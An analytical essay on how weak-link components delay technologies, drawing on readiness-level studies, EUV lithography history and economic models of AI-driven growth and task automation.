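The maximum rule needs a change when there is more than one way to do a job. If Tⱼᵣ is the date when route r to function j becomes available, each function is ready as soon as its first route is, and the system is ready when its last function is:

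T = max over functions j of (min over routes r of Tⱼᵣ)

In the earlier example, nine abilities are ready in 2027 and the tenth in 2035. A workaround for the tenth that is good enough by 2030 would bring the system's arrival forward to 2030, but one that takes until 2040 would leave it at 2035.

Even unpromising second routes help if every function has one. Suppose each of five functions has a main route with an 80 percent chance of being ready in time and an independent backup with a 50 percent chance. Each function then fails with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, compared with 33 percent without backups. In the table, a second route for every function halves the expected wait. A second route for only one of five similar functions brings the date forward by about eight months, while a second route for the slow component brings it forward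 by almost four years.

These figures also assume that the routes are independent, and two routes that both need the same missing part are hardly better than one. A route can have several components of its own, in which case its date is again the date when the last of them arrives. For example, an AI that relies on notes instead of learning has to write down the right things, find them again months later and use them correctly.

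Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, describes how James Watt converted the back-and-forth motion of his steam engine into rotation. A crank was the obvious way to do this, but Watt feared that another inventor's recent patent covered it, so he devised a "sun and planet" gear that produced rotation without a crank. He probably wouldn't have looked for this second route if the first had been open.

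### Effort moves to the bottleneck

So far the dates haven't depended on how anyone responds to them, but people who can see that one component is late can work harder on it. Suppose five components need 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 years of work by one researcher, and there are ten researchers. If two work on each component throughout, the first four are ready after 5 years and the last after 30. If the researchers on the first four instead move to the last when they finish, and ten people work five times as fast as two, everything is ready after 10 years.

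Usually they will not be five times as fast. If a team has to be four times as large to work twice as fast, the work takes 20 years even with the best division of labor, which puts the equivalent of nine of the ten researchers on the slow component from the start. Extra people also cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for two years.

Rosenberg argues that effort does often shift this way. Firms always want to lower their costs, but engineers need a specific problem to work on, and an obstacle that holds up everything else gives them one. Rosenberg calls such obstacles "focusing devices". In the 1890s, bicycle makers began using a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than their drills could bore the inside. They solved the problem with an oil-cooled drill that gunmakers already used for barrels. In textiles, the flying shuttle sped up weaving and created a need for faster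 spinning. Inventors then improved spinning so much that weaving fell behind, which led to the power loom.

Rosenberg grants that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and most of his examples are problems that somebody solved. He also limits his claim to problems whose solutions were "within the capacity of society at the time". His footnotes contain some exceptions. Sixteenth-century armorers knew exactly what their problem was, but armor that gave real protection against firearms was intolerably heavy. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds, and by the middle of the next century infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than leather. Farmers also lacked the training to solve some of their problems, which had to wait for soil chemistry and genetics.

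The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a technology that has fallen behind an advancing front. He took the image from a history teacher's account of the battle of Verdun. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview in American Heritage, his example is Edison's lighting system, which could not develop until its filaments lasted longer. Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid, because a front advances unevenly and sometimes falls back. The term also requires looking at the whole technology, since a part can only lag behind other parts.

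A component's slow progress in the past is a poor guide to its future if few people were working on it, because it will probably attract more money and talent once it becomes the main obstacle. Higher pay for the missing skill also helps, but Kremer thinks some bottlenecks may persist in public goods and in sectors where firms can't import what they lack because trade is costly or impossible. Extra effort is most likely to bring a date forward when somebody can profit from the solution and people already have some idea of how to find it.

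### Links between components

Components can also slow one another down while they are being improved, because a change to one may make another worse. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2011, model this as trial and error. Each component has a cost, and the technology's cost is their sum. At each attempt, an innovator

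1. picks a component at random;
2. draws new random costs for it and for every component it affects, d components in all;
3. keeps the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discards them.

After many attempts, the total cost falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and components do not affect one another (d = 1), doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each component affects two others (d = 3), the same doubling lowers the cost by only about a fifth, because a lucky draw for one component often comes with bad draws for the others. The total number of components has no effect on the long-run rate.

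When some components have more links than others, a component's pace depends on the one with the fewest links among those that affect it, since a change to any of them can improve it. The pace of the whole technology depends on its slowest component. To find the effective d, McNerney and colleagues therefore take the smallest number of links among the ways of improving each component, then the largest of these minimums across all components, as in the formula for dates with second routes.

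They simulated several designs with seven components. In one, the slowest component had an effective d of 4 and the next slowest had 2. The slowest component eventually accounted for most of the cost, which barely moved for long periods and then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. In another design, four components tied for slowest, and progress was much steadier.

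In this model, the costs of the components add up, so a poor component does not reduce the benefit of the good ones. The slow component comes to dominate the total only because the others become cheap. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), two of whom also worked on the earlier model, found something similar in solar power. "Soft" technology, such as installation methods and permitting practices, improved more slowly than hardware, and the share of soft costs rose. According to Deployment Lab's summary of the study, soft technology accounts for only 10 to 15 percent of the fall in costs since the 1980s, but solar power still became much cheaper. A slow component that adds to the cost is a much smaller problem than a missing one that stops the system from working.

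The solar study fits the model's general picture but does not test its formula. Testing the formula would require comparing many technologies, and γ is hard to measure separately. McNerney and colleagues also note that real designers use their knowledge instead of guessing at random, and can redesign a product to reduce the links between its parts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this model and its predecessors leave out the exchange between science and technology. Any of these could speed up a component that the model predicts will improve slowly.

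### Why value can jump

When components are complements, steady progress on each can produce sudden progress in the whole system, because improving one component raises output much more once the others are good. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the last component to improve was the important one, although a failure in any of the others would have reduced output just as much.

In 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited cutting tools made of a new steel alloy that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of about 22. Existing machine tools could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain, so most of the gain came only after manufacturers redesigned the frames, drives and controls.

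Watt also had to wait for a cylinder with an accurate bore. He made his first one by hammering tin against a block of wood, and he filled the gaps around the piston with felt, paper and oiled rags. This workaround gave him an engine to experiment with, but Rosenberg dates the engine's commercial practicability from John Wilkinson's boring mill, which could bore cylinders accurately. With a better workaround, more of the engine's value would have come before the mill, and the mill would have added less. The size of the jump to expect from the last component therefore depends on how useful the system is without it.

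### Components nobody listed

A forecaster can only include the components they have thought of. Adding a component to the list can delay the latest date but never bring it forward, so a forecast that leaves out something necessary will tend to be too early, even if every date on the list is right. With exponential waits averaging 4 years, a sixth component raises the expected wait from 9.1 to 9.8 years. If the system really needs ten components, the expected wait is 11.7 years. If each component has an 80 percent chance, the joint chance is 33 percent for five components and 11 percent for ten.

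Some omissions come from summarizing. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* warns that condensing a schedule too much may hide the points where paths merge, and with them much of the risk. Other components are easy to miss because they already work well enough. The frame and gears of a lathe caused little trouble while cutting was slow, but they turned out to be too weak for faster tools. Some components are not part of the engineering at all. According to American Heritage, Hughes's history of electrification describes how apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for years.

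However, a longer list is not automatically better. As with Kremer's waiter, splitting one component into two and giving each part the chance that the whole had before lowers the forecast without adding any new information.

Forecasters can also overlook workarounds, which makes their dates too late. An engineer listing the parts of a rotary steam engine before Watt invented his gear would probably have included a crank, and might have predicted a wait until the patent on it expired. Looking harder for missing requirements corrects only the errors that make a forecast too early, so forecasters also have to look for other ways to do each job.

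## Evidence from engineering projects: component readiness and delay

Engineers on large projects often record how ready each component was at the start, when the project was supposed to finish, and when it did. These records show fairly clearly that projects that start with unready components tend to finish late. It is harder to tell from them whether a single unready component is enough to delay everything else.

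### Technology readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale for how far engineers have proven a technology. NASA introduced them in the 1980s to judge whether a technology was mature enough to build into a spacecraft. The US Department of Defense adopted the scale in 1999, according to *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009). The table paraphrases the version in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), one of the agency's yearly reviews of weapon programs.

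| TRL | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principle holds |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, still on paper |
| 3 | The key function works in analysis and in lab tests of separate pieces |
| 4 | The pieces work together in a rough lab setup |
| 5 | A more faithful version works in simulated conditions |
| 6 | A nearly final prototype works in a realistic lab or a limited flight test |
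| 7 | A prototype works in real conditions, for example aboard a test aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The system has worked in actual missions |

At higher technology readiness levels, the version tested is closer to the final product and the test conditions are closer to real use. The levels do not measure reliability. The booster joint design that failed on Challenger would have been rated 9, because it had already flown on two dozen missions.

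An assessment starts with a list of "critical technologies". GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) counts a technology as critical if the system needs it to meet requirements and it is new or used in a new way. A warship needs its anchor, but the anchor isn't critical in this sense because shipbuilders have made anchors for centuries. The list therefore covers only the components likely to be late, and it depends on the judgment of whoever writes it. For the 2007 review, program offices chose and rated the technologies, and in most cases GAO did not check their choices or ratings.

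### Rating a system by its least ready component

GAO applies the minimum rule to readiness instead of quality. It calls a program's technologies mature only if every critical one has reached level 7, or level 6 for satellites, which are hard to test in space. A program with nine critical technologies at level 9 and one at level 5 therefore counts as immature.

The rule assumes that the system needs every technology on the list. Program managers can sometimes change the product so that it doesn't. In its 2026 review, GAO advises them to "off-ramp" immature technologies that would delay a first usable version, which means delivering that version without them and perhaps adding them later. A late technology then delays only the later version.

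Using the rule to predict dates also requires assuming that the component with the lowest level will be the last one ready. That assumption often fails, because some levels take longer to reach than others. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, quotes a Defense Department handbook's warning that TRLs "do not indicate the difficulty in achieving the next TRL level". Suppose a sensor at level 4 needs one more year of work and an engine at level 6 needs five. The engine will be ready last, despite its higher level. The formula for arrival dates takes the latest component date, so it needs a date for each component, which readiness levels don't provide.

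### Weapon programs

In the 2007 review, GAO compared programs that began development with mature technologies and programs that did not. Development costs had risen by 2.6 percent over the first full estimate in the mature group and by 32.3 percent in the immature group. On average, the mature programs were less than a month late and the immature ones were more than 20 months late. GAO had found a similar gap in cost growth a year earlier, 4.8 percent against 34.9 percent, in a review of 52 programs.

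The cost figures for 2007 give expensive programs more weight. If every program counts equally, development costs still rose much less in the mature group (7 percent) than in the immature group (56 percent). The result for unit costs, such as the cost of one aircraft, is much less robust. Unit costs rose by less than 1 percent in the mature group and 30 percent in the immature group with the weighting, but by 21 and 31 percent with equal weights.

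The mature group was also small. Only about six of the 37 programs with data on the start of development (16 percent) had mature technologies at that point. By the decision to start production, 67 percent of programs had mature technologies, so a third were preparing to manufacture weapons with unproven critical technologies.

Programs that met the Defense Department's own, lower standard of level 6 had cost growth of 8.4 percent, which fits the idea that more readiness means less trouble. That figure includes programs at level 7, so those that had reached only level 6 must have had cost growth above 8.4 percent.

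GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) statistically analyzed 17 programs that had entered production. Programs that followed at least one of three practices, including proving their critical technologies before development, had significantly less cost and schedule growth. GAO had called the first version of this analysis, which covered 15 programs, exploratory, and adding two programs does little to change that. Outside researchers who extracted data from GAO's reports found that immature technology was the major reason for early overruns, but also that programs with more mature technologies at the start of development tended to have larger overruns. The link between mature technology and smaller overruns is therefore less certain than GAO's yearly comparisons suggest.

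The Defense Department has accepted for decades that programs should start with mature technologies, but it hasn't consistently followed that principle. A newer "middle tier" route is supposed to produce a working prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that GAO judged seven of the eight current projects on this route immature, and that some technologies were below technology readiness level 3. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the department agreed when GAO again recommended starting with mature technologies or developing immature ones separately.

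### Spacecraft

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared the readiness of the technology at the start of 28 NASA programs with each program's schedule slippage, meaning the extra time it took as a percentage of the original estimate. The last column of the table applies the average slippage to a project with a five-year plan.

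| TRL at start | Average slippage | A five-year plan takes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages that falls by about 43 percent with each additional level. Each level has only about six programs, so the exact shape means little, and the steep drop between levels 5 and 6 could easily be chance.

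Low readiness makes the finishing date much less predictable as well as later on average. At every readiness level, even level 4, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. The worst slippages were roughly two and a half times the average, so the curve fitted to them gives about 210 percent at level 4 and 21 percent at level 8. Dubos and colleagues therefore recommend adding a margin to the estimate. For a program at level 6, they calculate that a margin of 30 percent leaves a 50 percent chance of overrunning, and 43 percent leaves a 20 percent chance. Those chances assume that slippage follows a bell curve, which 28 programs are too few to establish.

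Their readiness figure for a whole spacecraft is the average of its components' readiness, weighted by cost and rounded down to a whole number. They considered using the minimum instead but wanted to capture how much each component mattered, and they reasoned that a component with a small budget was either unimportant or nearly finished.

That reasoning is doubtful. If components at level 8 account for 90 percent of a program's cost and one at level 3 accounts for the rest, the cost-weighted average is 7.5, which rounds down to 7. A cheap seal that nobody has managed to make work could ground the spacecraft while hardly affecting the score.

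### What the comparisons can show

A team that wants an aircraft to do something no aircraft has done will probably need technology that is still immature, and it will also face a harder design, more complicated software and changing requirements. Any of these could cause delays even if the technology were ready. The comparisons between mature and immature programs therefore probably overstate how much time a program would save by waiting for its technology to mature.

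Both GAO and Dubos and colleagues measure lateness against a plan, so their results also depend on how realistic the plan was. GAO notes that program managers depend on keeping their funding, which encourages optimistic schedules and discourages bad news. New technology leaves more room for optimism because estimates for it are hard to prove wrong. Some of the slippage may therefore reflect bad forecasts more than slow work. Conversely, a team that allowed ten years for a difficult component and took ten would show no slippage, even if that component delayed everything else by years.

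Hindsight can also bias maturity ratings. GAO acknowledges that it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been many years earlier, and program staff who know their program ran late may remember the technology as less ready than it seemed at the time.

Even if immaturity causes delay, that would not show that one immature component is enough to delay a program. GAO's immature group mixes programs that have one unready technology with programs that have several, and the average used by Dubos and colleagues cannot separate them either. Both sets of results would look much the same if each unready component added a few months. A better test would compare programs with the same average readiness but different minimums. If one very immature component causes more delay than several slightly immature ones, the weak-link account is right. Later work by Dubos and Saleh comes closer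 to this test by treating a spacecraft as a portfolio of instruments and studying how differences in their readiness affect the delivery date.

### When ready components fail together

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly because one piece of software used English units and another expected metric ones. Sauser and colleagues point out that engineers had evaluated the two technologies separately. The combination could fail even if both were mature, and a list of component ratings would not have revealed the mismatch.

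They therefore use a second scale, the integration readiness level (IRL), which rates each connection between two components from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have identified and described the interface. At level 3, the components can exchange data they can both interpret, and at level 4, the system can check that the data arrived correctly. At level 6, the components must specify what they are exchanging, including its units, a requirement the orbiter's software would have failed. At level 9, the connection has worked in a real mission. Members of the group identified the weak connections when they applied the scale to the orbiter and three other space projects, but they already knew what had gone wrong.

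The system readiness level (SRL) combines both scales into one number. To calculate it, Sauser and colleagues

1. divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run from 0 to 1;
2. give each component's connection to itself a value of 1, and give pairs with no planned connection a value of 0;
3. for each component i, multiply the readiness of every component j by the connection between i and j, add up the results, and divide by nᵢ, the number of i's connections including the one to itself;
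4. average the results over all components.

In symbols,

SRLᵢ = (IRLᵢ₁ × TRL₁ + IRLᵢ₂ × TRL₂ + … + IRLᵢₙ × TRLₙ) / nᵢ

and the system's SRL is the mean of these values. A result of 0.40 to 0.59 corresponds to the stage of developing the technology, 0.80 to 0.89 to production and 0.90 or more to operation.

Kujawski works through a system of three components with technology readiness levels of 9, 6 and 6. The connection between components 1 and 2 is at level 1, the one between 2 and 3 is at level 7, and 1 and 3 are not connected. The three components score 0.54, 0.43 and 0.59, and the system scores 0.52. A reader could not tell from the system score that one connection barely exists. If engineers add a perfect connection between components 1 and 3, component 3's score rises to 0.73, which is higher than its own readiness of 6/9, or 0.67, even though its technology has not improved.

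Averaging hides a weak connection more in a longer chain. A chain of ten components could have every component at TRL 9 and every connection at IRL 9 except the middle one, at IRL 1. The two components on either side of that connection would score 0.70 and the other eight would score 1, giving the system an SRL of 0.94. The scale would rate the system ready for operation even though its two halves cannot communicate.

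Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, also objects to doing arithmetic on the levels at all. Both scales are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels but don't measure the distance between them. A 6 is better than a 3, but not necessarily twice as good. Multiplying and averaging these numbers treats the distances as meaningful. Numbering the same levels differently, but in the same order, would be equally valid and could change which of two systems has the better average.

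Sauser and colleagues compare their index to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordered grades into numbers. They accept that the index should not be used to compare different systems, and Sauser advises using it to describe a system's present state, not to predict its future. They also recommend looking at the separate component scores, which do reveal some problems. In their example, a US Navy system with made-up ratings, one component with the maximum TRL of 9 scores only 0.58 because both of its connections are at level 5.

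An average is the wrong way for the index to summarize complements, even if the arithmetic is valid. A student's good marks in history can offset poor marks in physics, but an excellent radio can't make up for a missing link to the antenna.

Kujawski suggests reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL instead. For his example this gives (6, 1), which makes the bad connection obvious. Finding a minimum requires only an ordering, so this is valid on an ordinal scale. He admits that managers still cannot use the pair to estimate how much time or money the next stage will take.

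### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows how one component can delay a machine and how chipmakers can manage without that machine. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned plate (a mask) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material (a resist). Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. By the early 2000s, the best production machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and EUV machines were expected to use 13.5 nanometers.

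Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The machine therefore needed

- a vacuum inside, and mirrors in place of lenses, polished to within a fraction of a nanometer;
- a mask that reflects light and has almost no defects;
- a resist that reacts to little light but still produces smooth, fine lines;
- a light source bright enough to expose wafers quickly, and reliable enough to run all day.

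Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so after eleven reflections only about 2 percent is left. The source therefore has to be extremely powerful. The design that eventually worked drops about 50,000 beads of molten tin per second into a vacuum and hits each one twice with a laser. The first pulse flattens the bead, and the second turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light.

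Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium with US national laboratories in 1997 to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. When the consortium showed a full-scale prototype in 2001, its members hoped for volume production around 2005. The target later moved to about 2009 and then into the 2010s. Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had begun production with EUV, and Taiwan's TSMC followed in 2019, about 13 or 14 years after the early target.

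The organizers of a yearly symposium on EUV ranked the most critical remaining issues. They put the resist first in 2005, the light source first from 2006 to 2008, mask defects and the equipment to find them first in 2009 and 2010, and the light source first again from 2011. The same three problems stayed near the top for years. Specialists with full access to the technology could name the likely causes of delay, but their view of which would be solved last changed over time.

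The components also affected one another's requirements. Early plans assumed a very sensitive resist and called for a source of about 115 watts. Resists that printed good lines turned out to need several times as much light, and the target rose to about 250 watts. A better resist could therefore have made up for a weaker source, up to a point.

Source power fell far short of either figure. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, shipped its first pre-production models from 2010 with a planned power of around 100 watts, but in 2012 they were running at about 10. They could print fine patterns, but much too slowly. As a rough illustration, suppose a wafer needs 15 seconds of exposure at 250 watts and another 15 seconds of handling, so the machine processes 120 wafers an hour. At 10 watts, exposure takes over six minutes and the machine processes about 9. More accurate mirrors or a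 faster robot arm would hardly have raised that output.

Money and people then moved to the bottleneck, as Rosenberg would have expected. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to invest in ASML and help pay for its research, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source. Even with this support, the source took around five years to get from 10 watts to 250. It reached roughly 80 watts in 2014 and 250 in 2017, and volume production began within about two years.

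The light source is a good example of a weak link, though it probably did not cause the whole delay. Even if the light source had been ready in 2009, mask defects would still have needed several more years of work. Another expected component proved unnecessary at first. Engineers wanted a thin transparent film to keep dust off the mask, but a film that could survive intense EUV light was not ready, so chipmakers began production without it and inspected their masks more often.

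Meanwhile, chips kept improving. Chipmakers put a film of water between the lens and the wafer in their 193-nanometer machines, which let them print finer lines with the same light. When that reached its limit, at lines about 40 nanometers wide, they split each dense pattern into two or more coarser ones and printed or etched them in turn. By Intel's figures, the 10-nanometer chips it produced in volume in 2019 had about 30 times as many transistors per square millimeter as its 45-nanometer chips of 2007. (These names are marketing labels and do not match any actual width.) Intel made both without EUV, as did TSMC when it began volume production of its first 7-nanometer chips in 2018.

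The workaround, multiple patterning, was expensive. Each additional pass needed more masks and processing steps, and the passes had to line up within a few nanometers, so more could go wrong. Intel's 10-nanometer process arrived about three years late, and the company partly blamed its heavy use of multiple patterning. EUV eventually became cheaper and simpler for the most advanced chips.

A forecaster in 2005 who knew that the light source was far behind could have correctly predicted a long wait for EUV machines, because their design required that component. A prediction that chips would stop shrinking until the source was ready would have been badly wrong, because chipmakers had another way to do the job. Even after EUV machines arrived, China's SMIC, which export controls prevent from buying them, made 7-nanometer-class chips with the older tools.

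## Evidence from the economy: how far tasks depend on one another

Chipmakers managed for years without EUV machines, though at greater expense. Economists have tried to estimate how much a few slow tasks hold back an economy. Their estimates help predict how much output would grow once AI had certain capabilities. They don't show how abilities combine within one mind, because they come largely from what firms pay for machines and workers, and no market sets separate prices for a person's memory and reasoning.

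### What firms pay for

In Jones and Tonetti's model, how much slow tasks hold back the rest depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper.

They infer this value from research on a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labor. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues surveyed that research and found a mean of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young about 0.4 to 0.5. When wages rise, a firm can put more capital into the tasks its machines already do, and can also give machines new tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first, so σ should be lower. If Gechert's mean is right, 0.3 is a little high for σ. According to the blogger Bayesian Investor, a later version of the paper uses 0.2.

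Spending on computers provides separate evidence on σ. Suppose the price of computing halves. If σ is 1, firms buy twice as much and spend the same. If σ is 0.3, they buy only about 23 percent more, and their spending falls by about 38 percent. In the United States, the share of business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously.

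A σ below 1 predicts the fall, but the earlier rise shows that something else also affects the share. Firms were giving computers new tasks, which increases spending on computers. If firms did this more slowly after 2000, that would explain part of the fall. The computer figures therefore support a σ below 1, but we can't tell from them whether it is closer to 0.2 or 0.5.

### Infinite software

The difference between 0.2 and 0.5 matters a great deal. Suppose AI made one input unlimited and free. In the power-mean formula with σ below 1, the exponent p is negative, so the term for an infinite input is zero. If that input used to receive a share s of all spending, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and output is multiplied by

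[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer if σ = 0.5. If σ = 0.3, the gain is less than 1 percent. The table gives the factor by which output rises in this and two larger cases. In the second row, AI does all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labor, or a third of GDP.

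| What becomes unlimited | Share of spending | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything but one-twentieth | 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The value of σ hardly matters for software, because the gain is small in every column, but it matters more than anything else for the last row. Someone who expects AI to take over most of the economy needs a fairly precise value of σ to conclude much from the claim that tasks are complements.

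The published version of Jones's essay assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, and finds that replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives this 19 percent increase when σ is 0.2, and would give a 100 percent increase if σ were 0.5.

These calculations also hold the rest of the economy fixed. In the second row, half of all workers have nothing left to do, and the formula doesn't move them to other work. If they could all do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, the number of workers on those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, output would then rise by nearly half instead of 19 percent. Retraining so many people would take years, and some would never be good at the new work, so the actual gain would probably be between those two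 figures.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines would have improved as fast as they really did, but only on tasks that machines already performed. They calculate that at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. (Productivity here means output per unit of capital and labor combined.)

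Machines would have become so good at the old tasks that almost none of the country's income would have gone to capital, whose actual share was 42 percent. Further improvements would then have been worth very little, as with software. In the model, replacing a worker brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do.

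To calculate this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed at each date, which they could not get from the official statistics they used. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but gave the job to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each sector, they

1. had it list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950;
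2. had it estimate how much of each task machines did, decade by decade;
3. averaged the answers, counting every task equally.

By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in the January version of their paper they named it the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the method could not show that freezing automation would have noticeably reduced growth. The paper does not yet give margins of error for the ChatGPT estimates, but Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get them.

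The result also depends on σ. The lost share of growth is at least 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and at least 134 percent if it is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. Because the calculation assumes a value for σ, the 87 percent is an estimate of how much automation mattered if tasks are complements, not evidence that they are.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output funds more research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds.

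In the slower simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the historical rate for businesses as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. This would fit the past fairly well, since American incomes have grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Charles Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

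In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is better read as the point at which the model stops being usable. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the usual rate, so its dates are illustrative at best.

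Income becomes infinite only if machines eventually do every task. If people always have to do 3 percent of them, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. The last missing component therefore sets the date of the explosion. But in the slower simulation, output over the next 75 years is practically the same whether or not machines ever do the last few tasks.

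Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, because damaging a single link can be enough to cause harm. An AI that is extremely good at software and little else would raise GDP only modestly, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect rapid growth. Nothing in it is specific to AI, he notes. Its parameters come from more than 40 years of data, and he thinks recent progress in AI may change some of them, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines on all tasks together, whereas companies would direct research at whichever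 tasks were limiting their output. This is Rosenberg's point about focusing devices, and probably Coey's best objection, since the remaining tasks will be the most profitable to automate.

Coey would also add "digital workers", AI systems that do human tasks and whose numbers grow with investment. The model can already represent an AI worker as a machine that performs the task, so adding digital workers matters only if their supply can grow much faster than other capital. That seems likely because software is easy to copy, though every copy needs a computer to run on.

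The estimates of σ are based on older machines, but they may still hold for AI because σ is a property of the tasks, regardless of who or what does them. A hospital with excellent diagnosis and no nursing is a bad hospital whether doctors or computers make the diagnoses. If AI can learn many more kinds of task than earlier machines could, the automation rate would rise, but σ could stay the same.

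Bayesian Investor mainly disputes the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti use data that end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of the recent progress in AI. They suggest that people will keep running kindergarten classes and rewiring old buildings for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030, and largely for that reason expects AI to outperform people by about then at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. The blogger predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's newer simulations, and thinks the model would produce similar growth if it used the earlier date for robots.

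Bayesian Investor also objects that the model has a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this in the paper. They count a new method, such as the tractor, as another way of doing an old task. They also tried letting the economy invent new goods that require new tasks, which made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions unchanged. However, a fixed list still leaves out the possibility that people stop wanting some old products and no longer need the tasks behind them.

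Bayesian Investor also claims that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. That is correct within the model, where firms can always build more machines. In the real economy, land, energy and minerals are harder to increase, and σ would still determine how much a shortage of them limits output. The blogger expects energy to become such a limit. The disagreement over growth before 2040 is therefore mostly about how soon machines can do physical work, which data on σ cannot settle.

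### Automation within a single job

Most people do several tasks in a job, so a machine that takes over one leaves them more time for the others. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) model this in *O-Ring Automation*. Like Kremer's formula, the model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together. A worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better when she spends longer on it. The machine does the task it takes over at its own quality, and the worker divides the time she gains among her remaining tasks.

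In an invented example, a worker has six hours for six tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. Output is the product of the six qualities, so it is 1 if she spends an hour on each task. If a machine does one task at quality 1, she has 1.2 hours for each of the other five, and output rises to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Even a machine half as good would raise output to about 1.2, because she does the other five tasks better. The table assumes machines of quality 1 that cost 2 units of output each.

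| Tasks done by machines | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Output minus machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.0 | −4.0 |

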